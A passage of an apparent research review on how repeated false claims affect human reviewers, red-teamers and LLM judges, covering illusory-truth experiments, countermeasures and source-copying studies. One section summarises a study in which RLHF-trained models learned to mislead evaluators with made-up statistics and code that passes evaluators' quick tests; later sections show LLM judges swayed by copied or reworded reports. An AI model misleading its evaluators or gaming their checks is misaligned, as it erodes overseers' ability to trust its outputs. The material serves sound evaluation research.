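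In *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, Clifford and Sullivan ran a survey experiment to find out whether researchers spread conspiracy theories by asking about them. The experiment comes closer to review work in two respects. It asked people for a verdict every time they read a claim, and it measured belief a week after the first reading.

A series of four online surveys began in August 2021 with 1,303 Americans, of whom 1,050 completed the last one about a week later. The final survey asked about 12 conspiracy theories. Most participants had already answered questions about four of them once and another four three times, and the other four were new to them. Some participants were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a conspiracy theory, for example that President Biden was avoiding public appearances because he had dementia. Others were asked to choose between the same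 theory and an ordinary explanation, such as that he wanted the media to focus on his policies. Both groups could also decline to take a side.

On average, participants endorsed about 21% of the theories they had not seen before. Among those who had to agree or disagree, one earlier question raised endorsement by 3.2 percentage points and three earlier questions raised it by 3.5. Among those who chose between two explanations, the changes were −1.7 and +0.8 points, and neither was statistically significant.

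The first result does not fit well with the TaskUs experiments. Saying whether you agree with a factual claim means judging whether it is true, so the agreement question should have protected people as rating accuracy did. Perhaps it invites less scrutiny, since people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. The protection may also have faded over the week. Or the effect may be less reliable than it looks. An earlier exploratory study by the same researchers found no effect, though it used few conspiracy theories and an unusual measure of belief. The difference between the two question formats was also statistically significant after one earlier question but not after three.

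People who chose between explanations became about three points more likely to reject the conspiracy theory and less likely to say they were unsure. Clifford and Sullivan conclude that people pick up whatever information a question contains. If that is right, a rater who compares a false answer with a correct one may learn the correct claim, while a red-teamer who reads false answers one at a time can pick up only false claims.

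The survey also tested whether being asked about some conspiracy theories made people more willing to believe others. A comparison with another 321 people, who saw no conspiracy theories until the final survey, showed no sign of this. That is mildly reassuring, although the participants saw only a dozen theories in a week, far fewer than a moderator reads.

### Knowing that a claim is false and minding it less

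A reviewer can grow more tolerant of a falsehood without coming to believe it. In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2020) showed 138 Americans six fake political headlines four times each. They then told participants that all the headlines they were about to see were false, showed them the same six and six new ones, and asked how unethical it would be to publish each, from 0 to 100. The new headlines averaged 70.4 and the repeated ones 66.4. Participants rated the two sets almost equally accurate, so greater belief does not explain the difference.

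In a larger experiment with 796 people, a single earlier reading lowered the rating from 77.1 to 75.7. The effect is small, but it appeared in all four experiments. In the last one, Effron and Raj did not tell the 296 participants that the headlines were false. This time repetition also raised belief in the headlines, by about five points out of 100. It lowered ratings of how unethical it would be to share a headline, and a two-point difference in these ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for how accurate, likeable and popular each participant thought the headline was.

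Participants in that experiment then picked four of the 12 headlines to show to people in a future study. On average they picked 2.25 repeated headlines and 1.75 new ones, so repetition affected what they did as well as what they said.

Effron and Raj suspect that a familiar falsehood feels truer even to people who know it is false, and that this feeling makes their moral judgment less harsh. If so, careful thought should reduce the effect. In a third experiment, they asked some of the 761 participants to write down two reasons before each rating and others to follow their first instinct. The effect was half as large among those who gave reasons, at 1.4 points compared with 2.8, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Another possible explanation is that people react less strongly to something they have seen before.

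Many red-teamers and safety raters have to judge how bad an output is, as well as whether it is false. A rater who has read the painkiller claim many times might still mark it as false but call it a minor problem when she would once have called it serious. A test of her factual knowledge would not reveal this. But Effron and Raj's participants judged the ethics of publishing political headlines, and repetition may affect severity ratings for AI outputs differently.

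### When the mix of cases changes

Reviewers' judgment of what counts as a violation also depends on how many violations they see. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. Earlier raters had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching.

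For the first 96 decisions, a third of the proposals were unethical. That share then fell in steps to about 4% for half of the students and stayed the same for the rest. By the end, the students who saw few unethical proposals were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. The other students judged them as before.

The researchers found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue or purple. In the dot experiments, the pattern persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid participants to stay consistent.

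As an AI system improves and its bad outputs become rare, this effect may lead raters to reject borderline outputs that they would once have passed. But when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue. A red-teamer who moves from ordinary conversations to a queue full of dangerous outputs may therefore start to let borderline ones through. Lin and colleagues cite a later preprint by Levari and others that, judging by its title, extends this finding to belief: "Blatantly false news increases belief in news that is merely implausible".

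The direction also depends on whether reviewers learn when they are wrong. Research on airport security and cancer screening had long found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which seems to contradict the results of Levari and colleagues. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reconciled these findings in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They showed people 600 dots and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Each person did this once with feedback after every answer and once without.

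Once blue dots became rare, the 51 people in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, and fewer when they did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "blue". In both cases, the criterion (how readily people said "blue") shifted, while d′ (how well they told the colours apart) hardly changed.

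Moderators seem to work mostly without feedback. According to Newton, Facebook audited 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator made each week, or about 4%. On that basis, rare violations should make moderators stricter. But an audit that could get someone fired may influence them more than its frequency suggests, and nobody in these experiments risked losing a job.

These shifts can happen even if every output in the queue is new, because they don't depend on repeated claims. But they can hide the effect of repetition or be mistaken for it. A rater who becomes more lenient after moving to a worse queue may have grown used to particular falsehoods, or she may be comparing each output with the worse ones around it.

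### People who rate and attack AI systems

None of these experiments measured whether red-teamers or people who rate AI outputs come to believe what they read. The closest to direct testimony comes from disinformation researchers, who, like red-teamers, look for false material knowing that it is false. Owen (2019), in Nieman Lab, describes a talk by Kate Starbird, who ran a disinformation research group at the University of Washington. Starbird said that members of the group had started to believe some of the conspiracy theories they were reading about. She also said they were so confused about what was going on that they had trouble reporting their data, which sounds more like difficulty telling what is true than like a new belief.

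Starbird's account has the same limits as the reports about moderators. Red-teamers may be better protected than her group because they often write the prompt that produces the falsehood, so they expect a false answer before they read it. Researchers could test this with Lin and colleagues' method, by randomly choosing which false outputs each red-teamer reads and then mixing those claims into a later test of what the red-teamer believes.

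For people who evaluate AI outputs, there is better evidence of a different problem, that training can make a model's mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people evaluate two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a model of human judgments, and the researchers tried two versions, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgments of this task. The second model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the quick checks that human evaluators tended to run.

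The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
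|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely improved at the tasks, but they had become better at defending wrong answers, using made-up statistics that looked authoritative and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as long on outputs from the trained models, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its mistakes misled people far less often.

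These models had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and evaluators had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). The exact percentages may not apply to other systems or to less hurried reviewers. But the increases are several times larger than the 3.2 points that repetition added at TaskUs. Each evaluator saw a question only once, so the increases came from changes in the text rather than from repetition changing the reader.

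If a newer model's mistakes became more convincing, a company's records would look just as they would if reviewers had become more lenient, because in both cases reviewers approve a larger share of wrong answers. The company could tell the two apart by keeping a fixed set of old wrong answers and occasionally mixing a few into the queue, giving each reviewer ones she has not seen before. If reviewers start approving more of the old answers too, the reviewers have changed, but if they approve more wrong answers only from the newer model, its mistakes have become more convincing.

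## What protects human reviewers?

At TaskUs, moderators who first rated headlines for accuracy did not later find the false ones more believable. Other researchers have tested this protection on other people and claims, along with warnings, labels and corrections.

### What people do or learn at the first reading

The averages below come from the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. A positive figure means people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, and a negative figure means the reverse.

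| Condition | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged truth at the first reading | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Warning before the first reading | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No warning before the first reading | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
| Warning before the test | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.48 | 66 |
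| No warning before the test | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 | 41 |
| Cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |

When people judged whether a claim was true as they first read it, repeating it later added little or nothing to their belief. Doing an unrelated task left them about as susceptible to repetition as reading alone did. By the rough conversion used earlier, an effect of 0.10 would raise a reviewer's acceptance of false claims from 20% to 23%, while an effect of 0.42 would raise it to 34%. These findings support the earlier suggestion that raters who check facts are better protected than those who score tone or helpfulness.

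The studies in each row also differ in other ways, so the averages aren't directly comparable. Headlines, for example, produce smaller effects than trivia. If researchers who asked for truth judgments also tended to use headlines, the first row would be low partly for that reason. Ye and colleagues therefore ran a regression that estimates the difference each design feature makes while holding the other recorded features constant. In that analysis, judging truth first reduced the effect by 0.32 compared with an unrelated task (interval 0.16 to 0.47) and by 0.46 compared with only reading (0.23 to 0.70). The regression can't correct for unrecorded differences, so experiments that randomly assign people to one task or the other are better evidence.

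*An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) tested whether judging the truth of headlines at first makes people less likely to believe them when they are repeated. American adults rated 16 headlines for either interest or truthfulness, then rated 32 headlines, some of them repeated, for accuracy. The first ratings used a six-point scale and the second a four-point scale, to stop people from simply repeating an earlier answer, which had been a possible explanation for the result at TaskUs. In the first experiment, with 172 people, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledged that the sample was probably too small. In the second, with 403 people, the difference was clear. People who had rated interest judged repeated false headlines 0.21 points more accurate than new ones, compared with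 0.01 points for people who had rated truthfulness.

Only half of that improvement came from lower belief in repeated false headlines, which the truthfulness group rated 2.18 on average, compared with 2.28 in the interest group. The other half came from higher belief in new false headlines, which the truthfulness group rated 2.17, compared with 2.07 in the interest group. The second difference may be due to chance. Still, a company that looked only at the gap between ratings of repeated and new claims could overstate how many falsehoods its reviewers would now reject.

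Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested claims about products from invented brands. In one experiment, 527 people read the claims and later rated repeated ones as truer than new ones. In another, 519 people judged each claim's truth at the first reading, and later rated repeated and new claims as about equally true. The two groups came from the same online panel and saw the same materials, but they were not randomly assigned.

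An accuracy question on a rater's form would take little time to answer. In an experiment reported in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, people took 5.6 seconds to rate a statement's truth and 4.1 seconds to rate its interest. At 400 decisions a day, the difference adds up to about ten minutes. But those statements were single sentences, while an AI system's answer may contain a dozen claims. A rater who gives the whole answer one accuracy score may not consider each of them.

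### When the reviewer doesn't know the answer

Brashier and colleagues suspected that judging truth helps only people who have relevant knowledge. They showed students a mix of true statements and false ones, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard", and asked them to rate either how interesting or how true each statement was. Later the students rated the truth of old and new statements, then took a quiz that showed which facts each student knew. The table shows how much truer they rated repeated falsehoods than new ones, in points on a six-point scale.

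| Test and first task | Falsehoods on facts they knew | Falsehoods on facts they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate test, rated interest | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Immediate test, rated truth | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Two days later, rated interest | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Two days later, rated truth | −0.09 | +0.17 |

Judging truth first stopped repetition from increasing acceptance of falsehoods when students knew the relevant fact, but made no difference when they didn't. The samples were small (68 students in the immediate test and 89 in the delayed one), but the pattern was statistically significant in both. In an earlier experiment in the same series, repetition raised acceptance of obscure falsehoods by 12 percentage points when students had first rated the claims for interest and by 5 points when they had first rated them for truth, so judging truth seemed to help somewhat even when students didn't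 know the fact.

The experiments by Bell and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this account. The brands were invented, so nobody could have known anything about them, yet judging truth still seemed to protect people. Bell and colleagues suggest that people tag a statement as true or false when they judge it, and sometimes remember the tag later. In *When Repetition Fails to Increase Perceived Truth*, Isenbart and Nadarevic tested a related idea, that people stick to the rating they first gave. People tended to do this, but it did not explain why they rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

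If knowledge protects raters, a company should send medical claims to raters with medical training, or give raters time to look facts up. If remembering their first verdict protects them, even uninformed raters get some protection, but they will also tend to repeat their mistakes, and comparing their ratings of old and new claims might not reveal those mistakes.

### How long the protection lasts

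Ye and colleagues write that the benefit of judging truth first disappears after about two days. They cite two papers for this, but in one of them, by Brashier and colleagues, the results after two days were almost the same as in the immediate test. The other, *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2025), is mainly about how recognising a statement affects people's judgment of its truth.

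*Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, an earlier paper by the same pair (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2014), gives clearer evidence of fading. When people judged truth at both readings, repetition had no effect after ten minutes, but it did after a week. Henderson and colleagues estimated the effect after a week at about half a standard deviation, measured against how much the effect varied from person to person. They also reanalysed the data with a method that allows for differences between individual statements, and reached the same conclusion about delay.

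People were unsure whether the statements in that study were true. Perhaps protection lasts as long as the knowledge behind it. Someone who knows about cheetahs can reject the leopard claim at any time, while someone who guessed has to remember her guess. This would explain why the protection survived two days in one study but was gone after a week in the other. It would also fit Clifford and Sullivan's survey, in which asking people whether they agreed with a conspiracy theory made them slightly more likely to endorse it a week later. But the difference between the first two studies could also be due to their different delays, so this explanation remains a guess. Ye and colleagues had too few studies of each kind to test whether the benefit of judging truth depends on the delay.

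Reviewers who see the same claims for months judge a claim each time they see it. The averages in the meta-analysis cover only a single earlier reading, so they are of little use in predicting what happens to these reviewers. Each new judgment might renew the protection, and a fact-checker who sees a claim every day would then never lose it. Or she might return to an obscure claim after a week, find it slightly more convincing, mark it as true and keep that verdict from then on. A company could reduce this risk by saving the source she used for her first verdict and showing it to her when the claim comes back, so that she relies on evidence instead of memory.

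### Warnings that some claims are false

The table shows almost no difference between people who were warned before the test and people who were not. The effect was somewhat smaller when people were warned before the first reading, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for other features.

This is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. Most of the "warnings" were a routine line in the instructions that some statements were true and others false. For many papers, Ye and colleagues could not tell whether participants had been warned. They also excluded studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect, which are the most likely to use a forceful warning.

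Single experiments on warnings have had better results. Brashier and colleagues report that in work by Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz, telling people to expect both true and false claims cut the illusory truth effect in half. According to a reviewer in the *Peer Review File*, the warning helped only when it came before the first reading, perhaps because being asked to judge truth already acts as a warning. Ye and colleagues similarly explain their own result by suggesting that a warning adds little once people are already judging truth. Other researchers have warned people about the effect itself. Mattavelli and colleagues count warnings as an effective strategy, while Calvillo and Smelter say that they sometimes reduce the effect but do not eliminate it.

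A general warning probably does little for red-teamers. They already know that much of what they read is false, and the average effect among people who received a warning was still 0.34. A warning might do more for raters who score tone or helpfulness, since nothing else in their task prompts them to doubt what they read.

### Telling reviewers which claims are false

Information about a particular claim works better than a general warning. When people learned or had reason to think at the first reading that a statement was false, they later rated it, on average, as less true than new statements. In the adjusted analysis, cues that a statement was false lowered the effect of repetition by 0.66 compared with no cue (interval 0.49 to 0.83).

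The kind of cue seems to matter, though some of the estimates rest on very few results:

| Cue that a statement was false | Estimate | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at the end of the first session | −1.12 | 7 |
| Correction straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Label | 0.04 | 5 |

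These estimates probably show how much each kind of cue changed the effect of repetition, compared with no cue. Ye and colleagues present them as effect sizes, and a reviewer took the negative ones to mean that each kind of cue reversed the effect. But their weighted average is about −0.68, which is very close to the adjusted difference of −0.66 and far from the overall figure of −0.18. If the estimates do show changes, labels did not alter the effect of repetition, and an unreliable source reduced it from about 0.4 to about −0.3. The counts for the different cues also add up to only 37, although the paper gives a total of 40. The ranking is therefore tentative, particularly for immediate correction, which has only two results.

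The figure for labels also does not show how much their wording matters. Ye and colleagues describe earlier findings in which noting that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little effect, while labelling it "false" removed the effect of repetition. Brashier and colleagues also cite research in which tagging only some fake news stories made the untagged ones seem more accurate. If a review tool flagged only the falsehoods that a company had already confirmed, raters might likewise trust everything else in the queue more.

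Source cues may also be less useful in review work than the table suggests. The category includes experiments in which everything from a particular speaker was false, so participants could judge a claim by its source alone. Bell and colleagues used more ambiguous sources, labelling some product claims as advertising and others as scientific studies, and varied the share of advertising from 20% to 60%. Among people who only read the claims, neither a claim's label nor the share of advertising significantly changed the effect of repetition. Output from an AI system under test is like advertising in that it is suspect but not reliably false. Knowing that a claim came from the system may therefore do little to stop a reviewer from believing the claim more when she sees it again.

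Corrections look more promising, but someone has to know the right answer first. They suit false claims that recur, because a company can check each claim once and send the result to everyone who has reviewed it.

### Workplace measures

Paying for accuracy and providing expert advice, two common ways to improve people's work, have done poorly in experiments on repetition. Mattavelli and colleagues cite a study in which repetition raised belief despite financial incentives. Brashier and colleagues cite an experiment in which it did so even when people had advice from someone they had been told was 100% accurate.

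Companies might also try to hire people who resist the effect. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) measured the effect twice in 166 people, about a week apart, with 20 repeated and 20 new statements each time. A person's first result was a very poor guide to their second, probably because the measure is too noisy, so a hiring test of this kind could not pick out resistant people. Such people may exist. Calio and colleagues describe a reanalysis of eight earlier data sets that found real differences between individuals, including some who trust repeated statements less.

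The case for rotation, limits on repeated items, seeded items and second reviewers is less direct and rests mostly on what other experiments suggest about how repetition works.

**Rotation.** Henderson and colleagues found that most of the effect of reading a claim once was gone after a month. Moving a rater to another topic for that long might help, although the effect could fade more slowly after dozens of readings. The rater would also have to avoid seeing the same claims in the new queue, and popular falsehoods turn up in many queues. The new queue may also contain a different share of bad outputs, and Levari and colleagues found that such a change can shift people's standards for borderline cases.

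A limit on how often reviewers see the same claim would have to be very strict. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, three showings produced about 80% of the rise in belief that nine showings produced, so a limit of three would prevent little. Grouping copies of a claim and applying one careful verdict to all of them would make more sense. However, software that matches exact wording would miss paraphrases, and rewording a claim does not seem to remove the effect.

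Many review operations check reviewers' accuracy by seeding the queue with items whose answers are already known. To detect an effect of repetition, a company would need two sets of seeded falsehoods that are equally hard to judge, one of claims reviewers have already seen and one of claims they have not. If reviewers pass more of the familiar claims, repetition is the likely cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 3.2 points found at TaskUs, the company would need roughly 3,800 verdicts on each set, if it treats each verdict as independent. A team of 100 could supply these with 38 verdicts per person on each set, but the results would apply to the team as a whole and could not show which reviewers had changed.

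Seeded items can also serve as corrections if reviewers learn the right answer afterwards. This should lower belief in those claims, but it may not make reviewers more sceptical of others. Regular feedback can change how readily they call something a violation. Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect with coloured dots.

**Second reviewers.** A second opinion helps most when the two people have read different material. Colleagues who work through the same queue become familiar with the same falsehoods, so they may agree and both be wrong. A company could instead send a sample of verdicts to someone who has not seen the claims before. Even excellent advice did not remove the effect of repetition, so it would be safer to count the second verdict separately and send disagreements to a third person than to let the first reviewer decide whether to change her mind.

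## Does a language model trust a claim more when its context repeats it?

Repetition can affect an LLM judge's verdicts only when a claim appears more than once in its context. This happens easily, for example when the judge searches for the claim and finds ten web pages that copy the same press release. Such repetition sometimes justifies more confidence, so the experiments need a standard for how much it should add.

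### When repetition should count

Suppose a judge starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a claim is true, a probability of 20%. It then reads the claim in a source that is three times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the odds triple to 3 to 4, or 43%. If a second source of the same quality makes the claim independently, the odds triple again to 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the second source only copied the first, it would have repeated the claim whether or not the claim was true, so the probability should stay at 43%.

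Many real cases fall between exact repetition and independent confirmation. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) gives the example of someone who buys two newspapers that based their stories on the same wire report. The two stories are better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker evidence than two stories that reporters researched separately.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate exactly how much related reports are worth as evidence in a simple case. One source issues three reports that agree, each with a 65% chance of being right. If the reports err independently, they are worth three independent reports. They are worth only 1.70 if the correlation between any two reports being right is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies.

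When a judge doesn't know how its sources are related, identical wording is a strong sign of copying. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 114 were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or licensed reprints. A judge should therefore gain little confidence from seeing the same text under several outlets' names, and none from seeing it twice under the same name.

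### Truth ratings after repetition

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test of the illusory truth effect on a language model. The researchers gave the same task to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and to 1,000 people in the UK.

Griffin and colleagues first asked the model to rate 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". It rated each one for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement is). They then listed those ratings in a second prompt and asked the model to rate 32 statements, half of which it had already rated. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different selections of statements.

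When the model had first rated a statement for a quality other than truth, repetition raised its truth rating by 0.54 points on a six-point scale, for a statement that would otherwise score in the middle. The increase for people was 0.26 points. Repetition did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment for the model or for people.

When the first rating was also for truth, repetition had no measurable effect on the model or on people. Like the moderators who rated accuracy first, the model may have repeated its earlier rating, which was in the prompt. The estimate for the model is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.44.

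This model judged facts poorly. On average, it gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating, while people gave it 2.0 out of 6. Its susceptibility to repetition is therefore weak evidence about current judges.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. They instructed each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. In the same session, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the surrounding posts and collected 336,000 ratings.

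The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Quality rated | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

For GPT-5-nano, the changes in truth and importance were not statistically significant.

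Bouleimen and colleagues included the other three qualities to separate the illusory truth effect from the mere exposure effect. If a model gives higher ratings to anything it has seen before, its truth ratings will rise even though repetition has no special connection with truth. They conclude that Qwen shows the mere exposure effect, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, and that Gemma shows the illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most.

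A general rise in ratings could account for much of Gemma's increase in truth ratings, because its ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Llama's truth ratings rose while its other ratings fell, which is the pattern one would expect of an effect specific to truth, but the increase was only 0.1 points.

Gemma and Qwen both rated repeated claims about one point truer, so either could pass more false claims when checking facts. For that task, the size of the increase matters more than whether repetition raises only truth ratings or other ratings too. The distinction is more important for a judge that scores answers for quality or helpfulness, because a general rise could inflate those scores as well.

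The increases in Gemma and Qwen are about as large as those in people. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, five showings raised truth ratings by 0.73 points on a six-point scale, or 15% of the scale's range. Gemma's increase was 16% and Qwen's was 17%. However, the people gave their ratings a week later, whereas the models still had all five feeds in their context.

Repetition raised ratings most for claims that a model would otherwise rate as false. In the line that Bouleimen and colleagues fitted to Gemma's ratings, a statement that would score 2 when new gained about 1.6 points when repeated, while one that would score 6 gained about 0.1. This may be partly because high ratings have less room to rise, but the low-rated claims are the ones a judge is supposed to catch.

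Differences between feeds explained 25.3% of the variation in ratings and differences between statements explained 24.3%, while repetition, the quality rated and the choice of model together explained 6.4%. Ratings were practically identical when the researchers ran the same feed again, so the feeds' share was not random noise. Unrelated posts can evidently affect a model's rating about as much as the claim being rated.

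Two features of the design make the results harder to apply to judges. Bouleimen and colleagues wanted to know whether models can stand in for people in social simulations, so they asked the models to play a person. A model that imitates a social media user may also imitate the user's credulity. The models could also comment on the repeated statement up to five times before rating it. If those comments treated the statement as true, the later rating may partly reflect consistency with the comments.

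### Repeated text and independent support

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared repetition with real support from a second source, which neither of the experiments above did. It tested 13 open-weight models from four families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers used invented people, places, products and organisations, so the models could not know the right answer from training. Each question came with tables of facts that disagreed on one point. For example, a civil registry gave an invented woman's year of birth as 1987, while a social media user gave it as 1986. The model chose between the two answers by giving a single letter, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They presented the tables in every order to cancel out any preference for an answer's position.

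Schuster and colleagues measured a source's influence by comparing these probabilities with and without source names. If a model gives the 1987 answer a probability of 50% without names and 60% with them, it favours the registry by 10 points. With one table on each side, the models generally favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

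- They printed one user's table twice, under the same name both times.
- They printed the table twice, under two different users' names.
- They printed the table once, with both users' names above it.

The next table shows how far each change moved the models' preference, in percentage points averaged over the 13 models. The baseline is one user's table, printed once.

| | Table printed once | Table printed twice |
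|---|---|---|
| One user | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 |
| Two users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Printing one user's table twice moved preferences by 30.0 points, although by the standard of the Bayes example it should have changed nothing, because the second copy adds no new source. When two users vouched for the same date, the effect was 6.2 points in one layout and 33.9 in the other, although by the same standard it should not depend on whether their table appears once or twice.

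Printing the text a second time added 28 to 30 points, while naming a second user added 4 to 6, so the models responded roughly five times as strongly to repeated text as to additional support. Even the small response to a second user may have been too large, because two users with identical tables could have copied from each other.

Both layouts with a repeated table reversed the models' preference, so that all 13 favoured social media over the government. Gemma-3-4B had favoured the government by only 3.4 points, so a small shift would have reversed its preference, but the shift was 33.2 points, enough to reverse a much stronger one. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither side named a source.

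Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect in people, but the model may simply tend to reproduce whatever appears most often in its context. The social media answer appears in two tables and the government answer in one, so a model with this tendency would choose the social media answer without treating it as more credible. The judge gives the wrong verdict under either explanation, though the tendency to reproduce frequent text might matter less in a judge that explains its decision before giving it.

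The models also could not decline to answer in these comparisons. In a separate experiment without repetition, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4% even though the tables conflicted, while four of the larger ones gave it between 40% and 56%. The experiment does not show whether those larger models would still give the option that much probability if one of the tables appeared twice.

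### Copies and rewordings of a news report

The experiment by Metales and colleagues is closer to a judge's work, because each model had to say whether a single claim was true. The researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people and presented them in short news reports from invented outlets. When the models saw no report, they accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the percentage they accepted after reading reports.

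| Judge | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 71 | 34 | 44 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 62 | 90 | 97 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 100 | 85 |

The first three columns differ widely for Llama and phi4, though they would be equal if the judges treated copies as one source. Three copies from different outlets raised acceptance from 6% to 71% in Llama and from 21% to 90% in phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report, so repetition could raise its acceptance only slightly.

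The models had no way to tell true claims about invented people from false ones. They accepted both at nearly the same rates, so their discrimination was close to zero throughout. The copies made them more likely to accept any claim.

The single-outlet results here differ from those of Schuster and colleagues, who found that repeating a source under the same name shifted every model's answers, including Llama 3.2 3B's. Here, three copies from one outlet did not raise Llama's acceptance, though they tripled phi4's. The difference in task may explain this, but nobody has tested that explanation. A model choosing between two rival answers may favour the one that appears more often, while one judging whether a single claim is true may rely more on how many outlets reported it.

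Copies had a larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, when it could answer "Unsure" as well as "True" or "False". With all three options, it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three identical copies, while phi4's acceptance rose from 33% to 96%. A judge that can express doubt may therefore lose that doubt when it sees copies. With only "True" and "False" available, Gemini's acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant increase. It already accepted most claims after one report, which left less room for copies to matter.

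Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim after three differently worded reports from different outlets. Some increase in acceptance is reasonable, since different wording can mean that reporters worked separately, but a language model can easily reword a single report. Metales and colleagues had three models rewrite 200 news articles each, and their software for detecting near-copies linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Repetition in an AI system's output usually takes the form of rewording, which also increased Gemini's acceptance the most.

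More copies did not always increase acceptance, as Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but without those its acceptance after ten copies was 61%, still well below 90%. Llama's acceptance also fell when the researchers placed three copies among seven unrelated reports, so a longer prompt may explain its drop. Koch and Zerback's readers grew suspicious of a claim that a newspaper interview repeated too often, but these results do not establish that the models reacted the same way.

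Knowledge reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When Metales and colleagues tested false claims that contradicted well-known facts, Phi4 accepted 7% with no report and 24% after three copies of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 16%. These increases include the effect of the first report, so the effect of repetition alone is smaller.

### False documents among search results

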